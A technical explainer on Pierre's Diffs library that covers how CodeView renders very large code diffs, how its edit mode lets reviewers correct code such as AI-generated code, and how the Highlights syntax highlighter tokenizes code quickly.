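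## CodeView: displaying very large changes

Almost any review tool can show ten changed files of 200 lines each on one page. With ten thousand such files, or two million lines, some tools show only one file at a time or make the reader load each file separately, and scrolling can become sluggish. Pierre built CodeView to show changes of this size on one scrolling page. Anyone can try it on DiffsHub by opening a public change on GitHub and replacing `github` with `diffshub` in the address.

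According to amadeus, the original release of Diffs could display a single file or diff, and users soon reported that it was slow. Pierre added a simple virtualizer and moved syntax highlighting to background threads, but large reviews still used a lot of memory and sometimes showed blank space during scrolling. Pierre then built CodeView with the goal of letting developers render any diff, which amadeus called a "deliberately impossible goal".

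### Three costs that grow with a change

amadeus sorts the difficulties into rendering, processing and memory.

Rendering is the browser's work of arranging elements and painting them on the screen, most of which virtualization avoids.

Processing is everything the program does to each file, such as parsing its patch or colouring its code. A step that takes one millisecond per file takes ten milliseconds for ten files, which is too short to notice, but ten seconds for ten thousand. If the work runs on the browser's main thread, the page freezes for that long.

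Memory is a problem even when the DOM is small. The reader may jump anywhere in the change, so the program has to keep the text and hunks of every file ready. The browser also has to find and free memory that the program no longer uses, and this garbage collection can briefly freeze the page.

Solving one problem can make another worse. Storing highlighted code, for example, saves the browser from colouring it again but takes up memory.

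### Why fast scrolling can leave a blank page

Most virtualized pages contain an element as tall as the full document would be, but they draw only the lines near the visible area. The browser can then scroll the page normally, so the scrollbar, trackpad and accessibility features work as people expect.

However, browsers usually scroll the page on a different thread from the one that runs JavaScript. If somebody drags the scrollbar halfway down a long review, the browser moves there before JavaScript has drawn the lines, and the reader sees blank space until they appear. A larger buffer of extra lines helps with fast scrolling, but no reasonable buffer covers a jump of 100,000 lines.

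Another method keeps the drawn lines in a container that stays fixed in the window. As the reader scrolls, JavaScript changes what the container shows, which creates the impression of movement. The page cannot go blank because the container never leaves the window, but a slow JavaScript update makes the scrolling stutter.

Developers usually run these updates through `requestAnimationFrame`, a browser function that calls a script just before the next screen update. Safari limits it to 60 calls a second, so on screens that refresh 120 times a second, script-driven scrolling looks less smooth than the browser's own. This mattered to Pierre because many developer tools use Tauri, a kit for making desktop apps that relies on Safari's engine, WebKit, on Macs.

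A program can also replace the browser's scrolling with its own scrollbar and its own record of the reader's position. This avoids the browser's limit on page height, but the developer has to reproduce the feel of scrolling on every operating system and make the replacement accessible. CodeView keeps the browser's scrolling, and amadeus does not explain how it handles the height limit in the largest diffs.

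### The Inverse Sticky Technique

Pierre calls its solution the Inverse Sticky Technique. The browser scrolls the code normally until the reader reaches the edge of the drawn region. The region then stops at the edge of the window instead of scrolling out of view.

CodeView relies on sticky positioning, a standard browser feature that web designers mostly use for headings. A sticky heading scrolls with the page until it reaches the top of the window, then stays there while the text below it keeps scrolling. CodeView instead applies sticky positioning to a region taller than the window.

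Suppose the window is 800 pixels high and CodeView has drawn 2,400 pixels of code. As the reader scrolls down, the top of the region moves above the top of the window. The region should stop when its bottom edge reaches the bottom of the window. At that moment, 800 of its 2,400 pixels are visible, and the other 1,600 are above the window. The top edge may therefore rise 1,600 pixels above the window and no further. In the browser's notation, a position above the window is negative, so the sticky offset is:

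```text
offset = -(content height - window height)
       = -(2,400 - 800)
       = -1,600 pixels
```

Scrolling up works the same way in reverse. The region should stop when its top edge reaches the top of the window, which leaves 1,600 pixels below the window, so CodeView can use −1,600 for both the `top` and `bottom` settings.

If the drawn region starts 50,000 pixels down the page, it ends at 52,400. The table compares what the reader sees at several scroll positions if JavaScript has not yet drawn anything new:

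| Top of the window | Ordinary virtualization | Inverse Sticky Technique |
|---|---|---|
| 50,800 | 800 pixels of code | 800 pixels of code |
| 51,600 | The last 800 pixels of the region | The last 800 pixels of the region |
| 52,000 | 400 pixels of code, then 400 blank | The last 800 pixels of the region |
| 60,000 | Blank | The last 800 pixels of the region |

At 60,000, the reader briefly sees code that belongs more than 7,000 pixels higher up. When JavaScript catches up, CodeView draws the correct lines and moves the region to its new position.

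One Hacker News commenter found this worse than a blank page because the content seems not to scroll. amadeus replied that this should not happen in ordinary use. JavaScript has 16.6 milliseconds to prepare each update on a 60 Hz screen and 8.3 on a 120 Hz screen, and the extra code around the window allows for an occasional late update. Users reach the edge only by scrolling so fast, or jumping so far, that they have no familiar line to follow anyway. That is convincing for a long jump with the scrollbar, but on a slow device updates may also arrive late during ordinary scrolling.

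Pierre still offers a lower-level virtualizer for pages that mix code with other content. The company warns that this virtualizer keeps a container in the DOM for every file, goes blank more easily and is generally slower than CodeView. There is therefore little reason to use it when the scrolling area contains only code.

### Estimating the height of a review

CodeView needs an approximate height for every file before it draws any of them, so that it can size the scrollbar and determine which file belongs at a given position.

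For a plain file, it multiplies the number of lines by the height of a line. For a diff, it also has to count the separators, the bars that stand in for hidden code. amadeus gives this simplified formula for the side-by-side layout:

```text
height = (line height × rows) + (separator height × hunks)
```

Take a diff with 12,000 rows of 20 pixels and 32 hunks, each with a separator of 30 pixels:

```text
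(20 × 12,000) + (30 × 32) = 240,000 + 960 = 240,960 pixels
```

The calculation is fast because Diffs already counted the rows and hunks when it parsed the patch, but it gives only a first estimate. If 100 long lines wrap onto a second row, the real diff is 2,000 pixels taller than estimated. The height of review comments is harder to estimate because it depends on what people wrote and how the application displays it.

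CodeView corrects the estimate gradually. Whenever it draws a range of lines, it compares their actual height with the expected height and stores the difference. It does not measure lines that the reader never visits.

Developers can make CodeView's height estimates inaccurate by changing the styles. If an application increases the line height from 20 to 24 pixels without setting the new height in CodeView, the estimate for 12,000 rows will be 48,000 pixels too low. Pierre Computer Company provides settings for custom heights and a test mode that reports wrong estimates in the browser's console. The test mode slows the page considerably, so developers should turn it off before release.

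Pierre recommends that applications link to a line by giving CodeView the file and line number rather than a pixel position, because later corrections can move the line to a different pixel. CodeView then works out where to scroll from its latest measurements.

### Finding the lines to draw

After CodeView identifies the files near the window, it has to find the first and last lines to draw in each one. Wrapped lines, comments and separators make the row heights uneven, so it can't find these lines just by dividing by a fixed row height.

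The older virtualizer could count lines from the top of a file until it reached the right place, which was fast enough for most files. In a 400,000-line hunk, however, a reader near the end might wait while it counted nearly every line, and it could have to count again after the next scroll.

CodeView instead saves checkpoints, each of which records the height at which a certain line starts. It finds the nearest one with binary search, which looks at the middle checkpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats with the other half. If the checkpoints were 1,000 lines apart, the 400,000-line hunk would have 400 of them. The search would need at most nine comparisons, and CodeView would then check no more than 1,000 lines.

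### Keeping the reader's place

A correction above the window can push the code the reader is looking at up or down. Browsers normally prevent such jumps with scroll anchoring, which picks an element on the page and adjusts the scroll position to keep it in place. On a virtualized page, that element may disappear at any moment, so CodeView turns the browser's scroll anchoring off and does its own.

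Suppose a reader is scrolling up through a file, and line 500 is the first line fully in view, 40 pixels below the top of the window. CodeView draws more lines above it, six of which turn out to wrap onto a second row:

1. Before changing the page, CodeView picks line 500 as the anchor.
2. It stores the line's distance from the top of the window, 40 pixels.
3. It adds the new lines to the DOM.
4. It measures them and finds that they are 120 pixels taller than expected.
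5. It checks line 500, which is now 160 pixels from the top.
6. It increases the scroll position by 120 pixels, which brings the line back to 40.

The reader sees no jump if CodeView finishes before the browser's next paint. CodeView can choose the anchor without searching the DOM because its layout record shows which line belongs at each position.

### The Linux test

Pierre first tried CodeView on some unusually large software changes. One moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Another updated the JavaScript engine inside Node.js. CodeView handled both, so amadeus next tried the difference between versions 6 and 7 of Linux, a patch of more than 700 MB.

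At first, displaying the 700 MB Linux patch used 2.4 GB of memory, partly because of how JavaScript engines store short pieces of longer texts. When a program cuts the line `const y = 2;` out of a patch, the engine may record only where the line starts and how long it is, instead of copying the characters. This saves time, but the engine then has to keep the whole patch in memory for as long as the program needs that line. Diffs cuts millions of lines out of the Linux patch, and any one of them could keep all 700 MB in memory.

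Pierre changed the parser to copy each line it needs into a separate string. Copying text usually increases memory use, but here it reduces it because the lines no longer depend on the original patch, which the browser can then discard.

The developers gave the problem to a coding agent, which could try a change to the parser, run the tests and measure the result. After about an hour, memory use had dropped to around 1.15 GB, a little less than half the original, and parsing took about 80% less time. The memory saving is larger than the 700 MB patch, possibly because JavaScript engines often use two bytes for every character in a text if even one character falls outside a basic set. The patch may therefore have taken up about twice as much memory as disk space.

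In Pierre's own test, the change made a large difference to this diff, but that is only one example. amadeus does not name the computer or browser and gives no parsing time in seconds, so an 80% reduction could mean a drop from 50 seconds to ten or from five to one. Also, 1.15 GB is still a lot for a browser page, especially on a phone. Pierre Computer Company promises only that CodeView should handle nearly any diff "that can fit in memory".

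### Avoiding repeated work

When a file scrolls out of view, CodeView empties the file's Shadow DOM wrapper and keeps it in a pool for the next file. This saves setup work and leaves less for the garbage collector to do. amadeus found a few memory leaks while making sure nothing from the old file remained.

The Linux diff exposed a different problem with display settings. Each file had its own settings object, so when a reader switched from two columns to one, CodeView had to update tens of thousands of objects, most of them for files off screen. Now every file reads its settings from one shared place. When a setting changes, CodeView redraws only the visible files, although it may also have to revise the height estimates. amadeus noticed that sharing the settings also saved 20 to 30 MB on the Linux diff, but described the figure as anecdotal.

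CodeView also relies on the application to give each item a version number and increase it whenever the item changes. This avoids comparing the old and new text of every file, which would take time with 10,000 files even if only one had changed. If the application doesn't increase the number, a reviewer may see an old comment or an outdated diff.

Developers using the React version can either keep the complete list of files in React, which is simpler, or let CodeView hold the list and send it individual updates. Pierre Computer Company recommends the second approach for very large reviews and for files that arrive gradually. DiffsHub uses this approach, according to the code that BaseHub reproduces.

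### Adding colour later

Shiki, the default syntax highlighter, may take a few milliseconds to colour a 2,000-line TypeScript file. On a 120 Hz screen, that could use up much of the 8.3 milliseconds available for each update, and several files may need colouring at once.

CodeView therefore does the colouring in workers, which are background threads that run JavaScript separately from the page, and shows plain text until the results come back. It also keeps recent results in a cache of limited size, so scrolling back to a file usually does not require colouring it again. When the cache is full, CodeView drops the least recently used results. An application can also request the colours in advance for a file it expects to show soon.

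The browser has to pack up the workers' results, send them to the main thread and unpack them there. amadeus found that with a file of tens of thousands of lines, this could take up most of the main thread's time, which the workers were supposed to free up. Pierre has considered having a server colour the code and send it in portions. Its newer highlighter, Highlights, usually performs best without workers.

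### Problems that remain

The Inverse Sticky Technique does not fully work in Safari. If somebody scrolls hard enough, Safari can fall behind in assembling the page and show blank space. amadeus wrote that this is difficult to provoke, and that Safari's developer tools make such problems hard to trace.

Layout and painting can become the largest part of the work in every browser during very fast scrolling. Pierre used coding agents to look for improvements here too, but with little success. Improving the parser was a much easier task for an agent because it had a known input, a correct output and a clear measure of progress.

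Very long lines were another weakness in May. CodeView leaves out lines above and below the window, but it still included the parts of a line that ran past the window's left and right edges. A single line of compressed JavaScript could add a great many elements. Diffs now shows only the start of any line over 1,000 characters, so the problem mostly arises when a reader expands one.

Virtualization also interferes with the browser's search. Ctrl+F searches only the text on the page, which in CodeView is a small part of the review. A reviewer who searches for a function's old name might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the code no longer uses it.

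GitHub ran into the same problem when it virtualized the page that displays individual files. GitHub's *Crafting a better, faster code view* (2023) describes how the company solved it by taking over the Ctrl+F shortcut and providing its own search.

By November 2026, CodeView also had a search panel. According to Pierre Computer Company, it searches off-screen files, collapsed files and hidden unchanged lines, and reveals them when the reader reaches a match. In a large review, it searches the visible files first and continues in the background, so the match count may rise for a while. Unless the developer changes the shortcut, it opens the panel only when the reader is working inside CodeView, so someone who has just clicked elsewhere on the page may still get the browser's incomplete search.

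### Objections on Hacker News

In the Hacker News discussion of CodeView, amadeus conceded to nerdypepper that nobody reads a 500,000-line diff, and called rendering one "a meme". But a change can get that large because it includes automatically generated test results or months of a team's work on a branch, and a reviewer may need only one file of it. If the display can open anything, neither the reviewer nor the tool's developer has to plan around its limits. This is a better argument for CodeView than the size of the Linux diff, because it also applies to the large but ordinary changes that coding agents produce.

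On Hacker News, amadeus described the structural comparisons that nerdypepper wanted as one of Pierre's next big projects.

Another user, akdor1154, complained that scrolling did not follow the finger smoothly in Firefox on a Nokia XR21 phone, even in the example linked from DiffsHub's home page. Small movements felt worse than large ones. akdor1154 compared it with a million-line demo of CodeMirror, a code editor for web pages. The demo sometimes showed partly drawn text, but they found this much less distracting than stuttering.

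amadeus replied that CodeView leaves scrolling to the browser, and suggested that the amount of data in memory might be slowing the whole phone down. Neither of them had measurements, and the exchange ended without an explanation. It does show that the technique's main promise, scrolling that stays smooth when JavaScript is late, did not hold on at least one phone.

Several people argued that browsers should handle long pages without such tricks. One of them built a page of more than 1.1 million lines by repeating a file from Linux 600 times, and reported that Chrome opened it without freezing. In reply, amadeus said that Pierre supports diffs of more than 36 million lines, with highlighting and comments, in all browsers. The test page was also much simpler than a review, with only one coloured box per line. A line with syntax highlighting, a line number and room for comments needs many more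 elements. Still, the test suggests that plain text would need virtualization only at much greater lengths than highlighted code does.

amadeus had anticipated some of this criticism in the article itself: "Should all of this be happening in a browser? Probably not." But Pierre's customers mostly build their products with web technology, so a faster native program would not help them.

### GitHub's approach to the same problem

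GitHub has also worked on large diffs. GitHub's *The uphill climb of making diff lines performant* reports that its pull request page used more than 1 GB of memory and 400,000 DOM elements in extreme cases. Each line needed at least ten elements in the single-column layout, or about 15 in the side-by-side layout, not counting those added by syntax highlighting. Each line also needed at least eight React components and 20 event handlers (functions that respond to clicks and other actions).

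GitHub did not start with virtualization. It first simplified the lines themselves, for example by replacing thousands of separate event handlers with a single one. It tested the result on a pull request with 10,000 changed lines, using a laptop that it had deliberately slowed down:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| React components | about 183,500 | about 50,000 |
| DOM elements | about 200,000 | about 180,000 |
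| Memory | 150–250 MB | 80–120 MB |
| Delay after a click or key press | about 450 ms | about 100 ms |

The number of DOM elements hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from the components and the code behind them. This supports Pierre's decision to render code as raw HTML instead of creating a React component for every piece, although GitHub changed too many things at once to show how much each change contributed.

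For pull requests with more than 10,000 lines, including the unchanged lines around the edits, GitHub added virtualization using the TanStack Virtual library. Memory use and the number of DOM elements fell to about a tenth, and the delay fell from between 275 and more than 700 milliseconds to between 40 and 80. For smaller pull requests, GitHub keeps all the lines on the page, partly so that the browser's search still works. CodeView virtualizes reviews of every size, so developers get the same behaviour everywhere, but even readers of small changes have to rely on Pierre's search panel.

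By September, GitHub had also rebuilt the diff display in its Copilot app. GitHub says people can use the app to review an agent's changes, run the project and create a pull request. The new display can open a million-line pull request with hundreds of review comments, according to *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026).

That is far fewer lines than the 36 million amadeus mentioned, but the comments test CodeView in a different way because their heights are harder to predict. A program can estimate the height of a million lines with one multiplication, but a comment may be a single word or a long discussion that grows as people reply. CodeView measures comments when it draws them and then corrects its layout. Pierre's published figures for the Linux diff cover only memory and parsing time, not how smoothly CodeView scrolls through a review with hundreds of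 comments.

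## Edit mode: correcting code during review

Edit mode lets a reviewer click into a diff and type a correction there. Reviewers often spot mistakes that take less time to fix than to describe, such as a wrong number or a missing check. In a read-only diff, they have to leave a comment and wait for somebody to act on it, or open the file in another program.

Edit mode is an optional part of Diffs. Developers import it separately, as `@pierre/diffs/edit`, so an application can wait to download it until a user presses an edit button. It has basic code editor features such as undo, multiple cursors, and search and replace. In August 2026, Pierre Computer Company wrote that edit mode is not a full development environment and recommended it for reviewing and correcting AI-generated code.

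### What a keystroke changes

A read-only diff can compare two versions and colour the code once. In an editor, a single keystroke can make all of that out of date. Diffs has to update four things:

- **The text.** Diffs turns on `contentEditable`, the browser feature that lets people type into a page element, so pasting and phone keyboards work as usual. It also keeps its own copy of the document, which each keystroke updates.
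- **The diff.** Diffs works out the hunks again from the edited text. If they came from a Git patch, it leaves them alone until the first edit, after which they may look slightly different from Git's.
- **The colours.** Diffs recolours the lines that changed. It does this on the browser's main thread, even if background workers colour every other file on the page.
- **The comments.** A new line pushes down everything below it, including any comments.

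Reviewers can edit only the new version of a file. In the single-column layout, deleted lines stay visible, but reviewers can't edit them. Unchanged code that was hidden stays hidden, and the arrow keys skip it. If a search or an undo leads to a hidden line, Diffs reveals just enough code to show it.

Pierre's guide to edit mode gives no timings, so it is hard to know how quickly Diffs does all this in a long file. Zed, a code editor with its own editable side-by-side diff, has a similar problem. *Split Diffs are Here* explains that Zed recalculates the positions of everything it displays between lines on every keystroke. Zed's developers had to speed up this calculation before the diffs could handle thousands of changed files, because people soon notice even a tiny delay on every keystroke.

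### Following a comment from line 12 to line 14

Suppose an agent has changed line 12 of a payment program so that it also sends the currency. A colleague has commented on the new line, asking what happens if the amount is zero:

```text
11    const amount = total(order);
12    return send(amount, order.currency);    [comment]
13  }
```

The reviewer decides to add the missing check. Pressing Enter at the end of line 11 creates an empty line 12, and the comment moves to line 13 with its code. Typing `if (amount === 0)` does not move it again, because the number of lines stays the same. The reviewer then presses Enter a second time, which moves the comment to line 14, and types `return null;`:

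```text
11    const amount = total(order);
12    if (amount === 0)
13      return null;
14    return send(amount, order.currency);    [comment]
15  }
```

The agent deleted one line and added one, and the diff now shows one deletion and three additions. A comment on line 12 of the old file would not have moved, because nobody can edit that version. Comments about the whole file also do not move.

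What happens to the comment next depends on what the reviewer does:

| Reviewer's next action | Comment |
|---|---|
| Undoes the whole edit | Returns to line 12 |
| Deletes the text of line 14 but leaves the line empty | Stays on line 14 |
| Joins line 14 to the end of line 13 | Moves to line 13 |
| Deletes line 14 completely | Disappears, but comes back with undo |

The last case means a reviewer can remove a colleague's question by deleting the code it refers to. When editing ends, Diffs gives the application both the original and the remaining comments, so the application can keep the discussion somewhere else.

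Pierre advises developers to give each comment an identifier that does not depend on its position. If an application stored a half-written reply under "line 12", the reply would end up beside the new `if` statement.

### Starting an editing session

An editing session starts when the application turns on editing for a file. If Diffs has only a patch, it first loads both complete versions of the file through `loadDiffFiles`, just as it does when a reader opens hidden lines. Without that function, the session cannot start. If loading fails, Diffs logs the error and tries again the next time it draws the file.

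Diffs may also wait for a background worker to finish colouring the file, to avoid repeating the work. The developer must first turn on the `useTokenTransformer` option, which adds information about each coloured fragment to the page. Without the option, Diffs recolours the whole file on the main thread when editing begins. The extra information makes the page larger, so the option makes most sense for files that people are likely to edit.

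In React and in CodeView, Diffs then automatically attaches an editor to the displayed file. In plain JavaScript, the developer calls `prepareForEditing()`, waits for it to finish and then attaches the editor. CodeView gives every file its own editor, so a reviewer can leave one correction half finished, scroll to another file and come back later.

### Following the changes

Each time the text changes, Diffs calls the application's `onEditChange` function with the edited file, the comments in their current positions and a list of the exact edits. The application can use these to save a draft or check the code for mistakes. Line numbers start at zero in the list of edits but at one in comments, so an edit on line 12 is listed as line 11.

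The application should not pass the edited file back to Diffs after each keystroke, because the editor already has it. Doing so inside `onEditChange` raises an error. `onEditChange` also runs as soon as the text changes, possibly before the new text is on the screen, so reading the code from the page at that moment may return the old version.

### Accepting or rejecting the result

The session ends when the application switches editing off or removes the file from the page. Diffs then calls another function, `onEditComplete`, even if the reviewer changed nothing. CodeView's version is called `onItemEditComplete`. A simple one for a diff might look like this:

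```js
onEditComplete(event) {
  fileDiff = event.fileDiff;
  comments = event.lineAnnotations;
  return 'accept';
}
```

The first two lines store the edited diff and its comments in the application. Returning `'accept'` keeps the edited version on the screen, and returning `'reject'` brings back the latest version the application supplied. An application with Save and Cancel buttons would return `'accept'` if the reviewer pressed Save and `'reject'` if they pressed Cancel.

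If the application does not provide this function, Diffs rejects the edit. Pierre Computer Company does not explain why, but a good reason is that the application still has the old file and, without the function, may never have stored the new one. If Diffs kept the correction on the screen, the reviewer could approve the change believing it included the correction, which would then disappear the next time the application drew its own copy. Rejecting the edit makes the problem obvious immediately, although a reviewer may lose some work if the developer forgot the function.

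Accepting an edit has no effect if the file has already left the page. Diffs still calls `onEditComplete`, which gives the application a last chance to store the text.

### Keeping a draft

When a session ends, Diffs by default discards the undo history and any text the application did not accept. A developer can keep both by naming the session with an `editStateKey`. If the reviewer reopens the file, the editor can then restore the earlier text, undo history and cursor position. Diffs keeps up to 100 inactive sessions for plain files and another 100 for diffs, unless the developer changes the limit.

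These sessions exist only in the browser's memory, so reloading the page erases them. To protect a draft from a reload, the application has to save the text itself, for example in the browser's local storage or on a server, and give it to a new editor when the page opens again. It can save the cursor and scroll position too, but not the undo history:

| | Without a key | With a key | Draft saved by the application |
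|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccepted text survives closing the editor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaccepted text survives a page reload | No | No | Yes |
| Undo history survives closing the editor | No | Yes | No |
| Undo history survives a page reload | No | No | No |

An application can combine the two methods, using a key while the page is open and a saved draft after a reload.

Rejecting an edit does not erase a session that has a key, so a reviewer who presses Cancel and later reopens the file may find the cancelled text still there. If Cancel is meant to discard the edit, the application also has to clear the stored session.

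### Saving the file

Edit mode changes the code shown in the browser, but it does not write to a disk or to Git. After the reviewer adds the check for a zero amount, the application has to send the new file to wherever the project is stored. To include the correction in a pull request, the application also has to commit it to the right branch.

`onEditComplete` must return "accept" or "reject" immediately, so it cannot wait for a slow server. An application can save the file before ending the session, or accept the edit first and warn the reviewer if saving fails. Saving first is safer because the reviewer still has the editor open if the save fails.

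### When an agent edits the same file

While the reviewer adds the check on lines 12 and 13, an agent might change line 30 of the same file. Diffs does not merge their work, and the application can lose either change:

- If the application passes the agent's version to Diffs, the editor replaces the text with it. The agent's version does not contain the reviewer's two lines, so they disappear. The editor normally treats the replacement as one edit, so the reviewer can undo it, but that also removes the agent's change from the editor.
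- If the application ignores the agent's version and later saves the reviewer's, it overwrites line 30.

To preserve both changes, the application could keep a copy of the file from the start of the session and use it to merge the two versions, much as Git merges branches. A simpler solution is to stop the agent from writing to a file while somebody is editing it. At a minimum, the application should check before saving that the stored file has not changed since the session began.

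Diffs can display other people's cursors and selections, but the application has to supply their positions and keep everyone's text in sync. The application could also use this feature to show where an agent is working.

### Suggestions and warnings

An application can connect edit mode to an AI model that suggests the next edit. About 300 milliseconds after the reviewer stops typing, the editor sends the application some of the code around the cursor and a record of recent edits. The application passes these to whichever model its developer has chosen, and the editor shows the suggestion in faint text. The reviewer presses Tab to accept it or Esc to dismiss it. Pierre's demo uses Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral.

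The feature is off by default. Developers who turn it on can exclude certain files, such as those that should not go to an outside model.

Edit mode can also underline mistakes and show an explanation when the reviewer points at one. Another program has to find the mistakes.

### What reviewers cannot edit

Pierre documents several restrictions:

- Reviewers cannot edit an added or deleted file if Diffs has only its patch. For an added file, the application can get around this by supplying the complete text. A deleted file has no new version to edit.
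- They cannot edit a changed file from a patch unless the application can load both complete versions.
- They cannot type in the merge-conflict view.
- They can replace text in only one file at a time. CodeView can search a whole review, but it offers replacement only within the file that somebody is editing.
- Two open editors of the same type cannot share an `editStateKey`.

The restriction on added files is the most inconvenient for reviewing an agent's work, because agents often create new files. It is also a little surprising, since the patch for a new file already contains every line of that file.

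Edit mode replaces text in only one file at a time, so it is a poor choice for large corrections. To rename a function that appears in ten files, a reviewer would have to open and edit each one. Asking the agent to do it or using an ordinary code editor would be easier.

### Release and maturity

Pierre does not give a release date for edit mode in its documentation, but it featured the mode on the Diffs home page by early August 2026, when the library was at version 1.3.5. Pierre called it experimental that month and a beta by late November, so it had not reached a stable release when OpenAI praised it in the acquisition announcement.

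Edit mode changed a good deal between August and November:

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that move during an edit | The application stores each new position | The editor keeps the positions until the session ends |
| Collapsing a file in CodeView | Ends the session | Pauses the session |
| Closing CodeView during an edit | The application gets no notice | Diffs calls the completion function |
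| Ending a CodeView session without changes | The application gets no notice | Diffs calls the completion function |

The new behaviour is safer, particularly when somebody closes a review with unfinished work, but an application written for the August version may need changes. For example, an application that still sends the comments back after every edit can now put them on the wrong lines. Developers who use edit mode during the beta should therefore test it again before installing an update.

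## Highlights: colouring code at speed

In edit mode, Diffs has to recolour the changed lines after every keystroke, so a slow highlighter can make typing lag. Pierre wrote its own highlighter, Highlights, to do this much faster than Shiki, the established highlighter that Diffs uses by default. Highlights also works without Diffs, on any page that shows code.

### From a line of code to colours

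Highlighting has two steps, which Visual Studio Code's *Syntax Highlight Guide* calls tokenization and theming. Tokenization splits the text into tokens, such as a keyword or a number. Theming then gives each kind of token a colour. Take this line from the timer project, with a comment added:

```ts
const pause = 10; // minutes
```

Leaving out the spaces, a highlighter might divide it like this:

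| Token | Starts at | Kind | Possible colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `const` | 0 | Keyword | Purple |
| `pause` | 6 | Variable | Black |
| `=` | 12 | Operator | Black |
| `10` | 14 | Number | Blue |
| `;` | 16 | Punctuation | Black |
| `// minutes` | 18 | Comment | Grey |

The highlighter can't choose a colour from the characters alone. If the comment were `// 10 minutes`, the second 10 should be grey because it's part of the comment.

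Tokenization takes most of the computation, and its result does not depend on the theme, so Highlights can tokenize the code once and produce both light and dark colours. It can also refer to colours by name, so that switching to dark mode only changes the colour assigned to each name.

### Shiki's grammars and Pierre's lexers

Shiki uses TextMate grammars, a format that began in a Mac text editor and that Visual Studio Code also uses. A grammar is a list of rules, most of which pair a kind of token with a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. For example, `\d+` matches one or more digits. The highlighter repeatedly looks for the rule that matches earliest in the rest of the line, marks the matching text and continues after it. It may have to try dozens of patterns to process a single equals sign.

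A separate program, the regular-expression engine, does the matching. According to Shiki's *RegExp Engines*, Shiki normally uses Oniguruma, an engine written in C and compiled to WebAssembly. Diffs also offers Oniguruma but defaults to the engine that uses JavaScript's own regular expressions.

The great advantage of these grammars is that many people use and maintain them. Shiki takes its languages and themes from Visual Studio Code, so when somebody fixes a grammar for the editor, Shiki's users eventually get the fix too.

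Highlights instead has a lexer for each language, a small program that goes through the code from left to right and reads most characters only once. In our line, it reads the letters of `const` up to the space and recognises the word as a keyword. At the digit `1`, it recognises the start of a number and reads on until the digits stop. When it reaches a slash, it checks the next character, and if that is also a slash, it treats the rest of the line as a comment.

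Pierre wrote these lexers by hand in WebAssembly Text, the human-readable form of WebAssembly. Programmers usually write in a language such as Rust and let a compiler produce the WebAssembly. Writing it directly gives Pierre close control over memory and over each instruction, but the code is hard to read. Adding 1 and 2 looks like this:

```wat
(i32.add (i32.const 1) (i32.const 2))
```

Far more programmers can fix a regular expression than can fix a lexer written this way, so Pierre will probably get less outside help with mistakes than the maintainers of TextMate grammars do.

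The main Highlights package contains all the lexers in one WebAssembly module, so a page never has to wait for a grammar to download. Developers who want a smaller download can choose individual languages, but they also need lexers for any embedded languages they want coloured. With only the HTML and TypeScript lexers, for instance, Highlights colours the scripts in a web page but shows its CSS as plain text.

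Pierre listed 84 languages for Highlights in October. In mid-November, it used 148 in a download test of Words, its library for displaying Markdown, which can use Highlights for code blocks. By late November, Pierre listed 190, so more than half of the lexers were only weeks old.

### What a line inherits from the one above

A highlighter often needs to know what came earlier in the file:

```text
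1  const work = 25;
2  const pause = 10;
3  const rounds = 4;
4  /* The timer repeats
5     these values. */
6  start(work, pause);
```

Line 5 is part of a comment only because line 4 opened one, so Highlights saves the lexer's state at the end of each line. Here, the state is either "in code" or "in a comment". In other files, it might record a string that continues over several lines, or a script inside a web page.

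`LiveTokenizer`, which handles editable documents in Highlights, uses the saved states to avoid recolouring the whole file. If somebody changes 25 to 30 on line 1, the line still ends in code, so the colouring below it can't have changed and Highlights stops there.

If the person types `/*` at the end of line 1, the new comment swallows the next few lines:

| Line | State at its end before the edit | State at its end after the edit | What Highlights does |
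|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In code | In a comment | Continues |
| 2 | In code | In a comment | Continues |
| 3 | In code | In a comment | Continues |
| 4 | In a comment | In a comment | Stops |

The `/*` on line 4 is now just text in the longer comment, but the line ends in the same state as before, so lines 5 and 6 keep their colours. Highlights would process only the first four lines even if the file had 10,000. But if the file had no comment on lines 4 and 5, no `*/` would close the new one, and Highlights would have to recolour every line to the end of the file as a comment.

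To keep typing smooth in such cases, the application can specify which lines are visible. Highlights first processes any affected lines above them, because colouring the visible lines requires their final state, and then processes the visible lines. It recolours the rest in short bursts in the background, so some lines may have outdated colours until it finishes. An application that needs the whole document at once, perhaps to export it, can call `flush()` to finish the recolouring immediately.

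A developer can set Highlights to leave lines above a certain length uncoloured, but the lexer still reads each one to the end to keep its state correct, since the line might open a comment that continues on the next.

`LiveTokenizer` also marks the parts of each line inside strings, comments and regular expressions. An editor that highlights matching brackets can use this to ignore a bracket in a comment.

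Editors that use TextMate grammars already save the state after each line, and edit mode works with either highlighter. The two highlighters differ mainly in how quickly they process each line.

### Colouring code as an agent writes it

An agent's output arrives in chunks, which can end anywhere, even in the middle of a word. Highlights has a second tool for this, `StreamTokenizer`, which holds back each line until it is complete:

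| What arrives | What `StreamTokenizer` returns |
|---|---|
| `const pau` | Nothing |
| `se = 10;`, a line break, `const ro` | The tokens of `const pause = 10;` |
| `unds = 4;` and the end of the stream | The tokens of `const rounds = 4;` |

It saves the lexer's state between chunks, so it has to process each line only once. A simpler program might recolour everything it has received whenever a new line arrives. For 1,000 lines, it would process one line, then two, then three, and so on:

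```text
1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 1,000 = (1,000 × 1,001) / 2 = 500,500 lines
```

`StreamTokenizer` would process 1,000. With a fast lexer, the simpler method might be adequate for a short answer, but the wasted work grows roughly with the square of the answer's length.

`StreamTokenizer` returns only complete lines, so an application has to show the line an agent is still writing without colours or use `LiveTokenizer` for it. Each stream also keeps its own copy of the WebAssembly program in memory. Highlights frees that memory when the stream ends normally, but if a user stops the agent early, the application has to cancel the stream or free the memory itself.

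### Pierre's speed and memory tests

Pierre has published two sets of measurements, both made on a computer with Apple's M4 Pro chip. On 5 October 2026, it compared how quickly Highlights and Shiki 4.4.1 turn large files into HTML:

| File | Size | Highlights compared with Shiki |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 517 KiB | 298 times faster |
| CSS | 379 KiB | 244 times faster |
| HTML | 474 KiB | 220 times faster |
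| JSON with comments | 292 KiB | 157 times faster |

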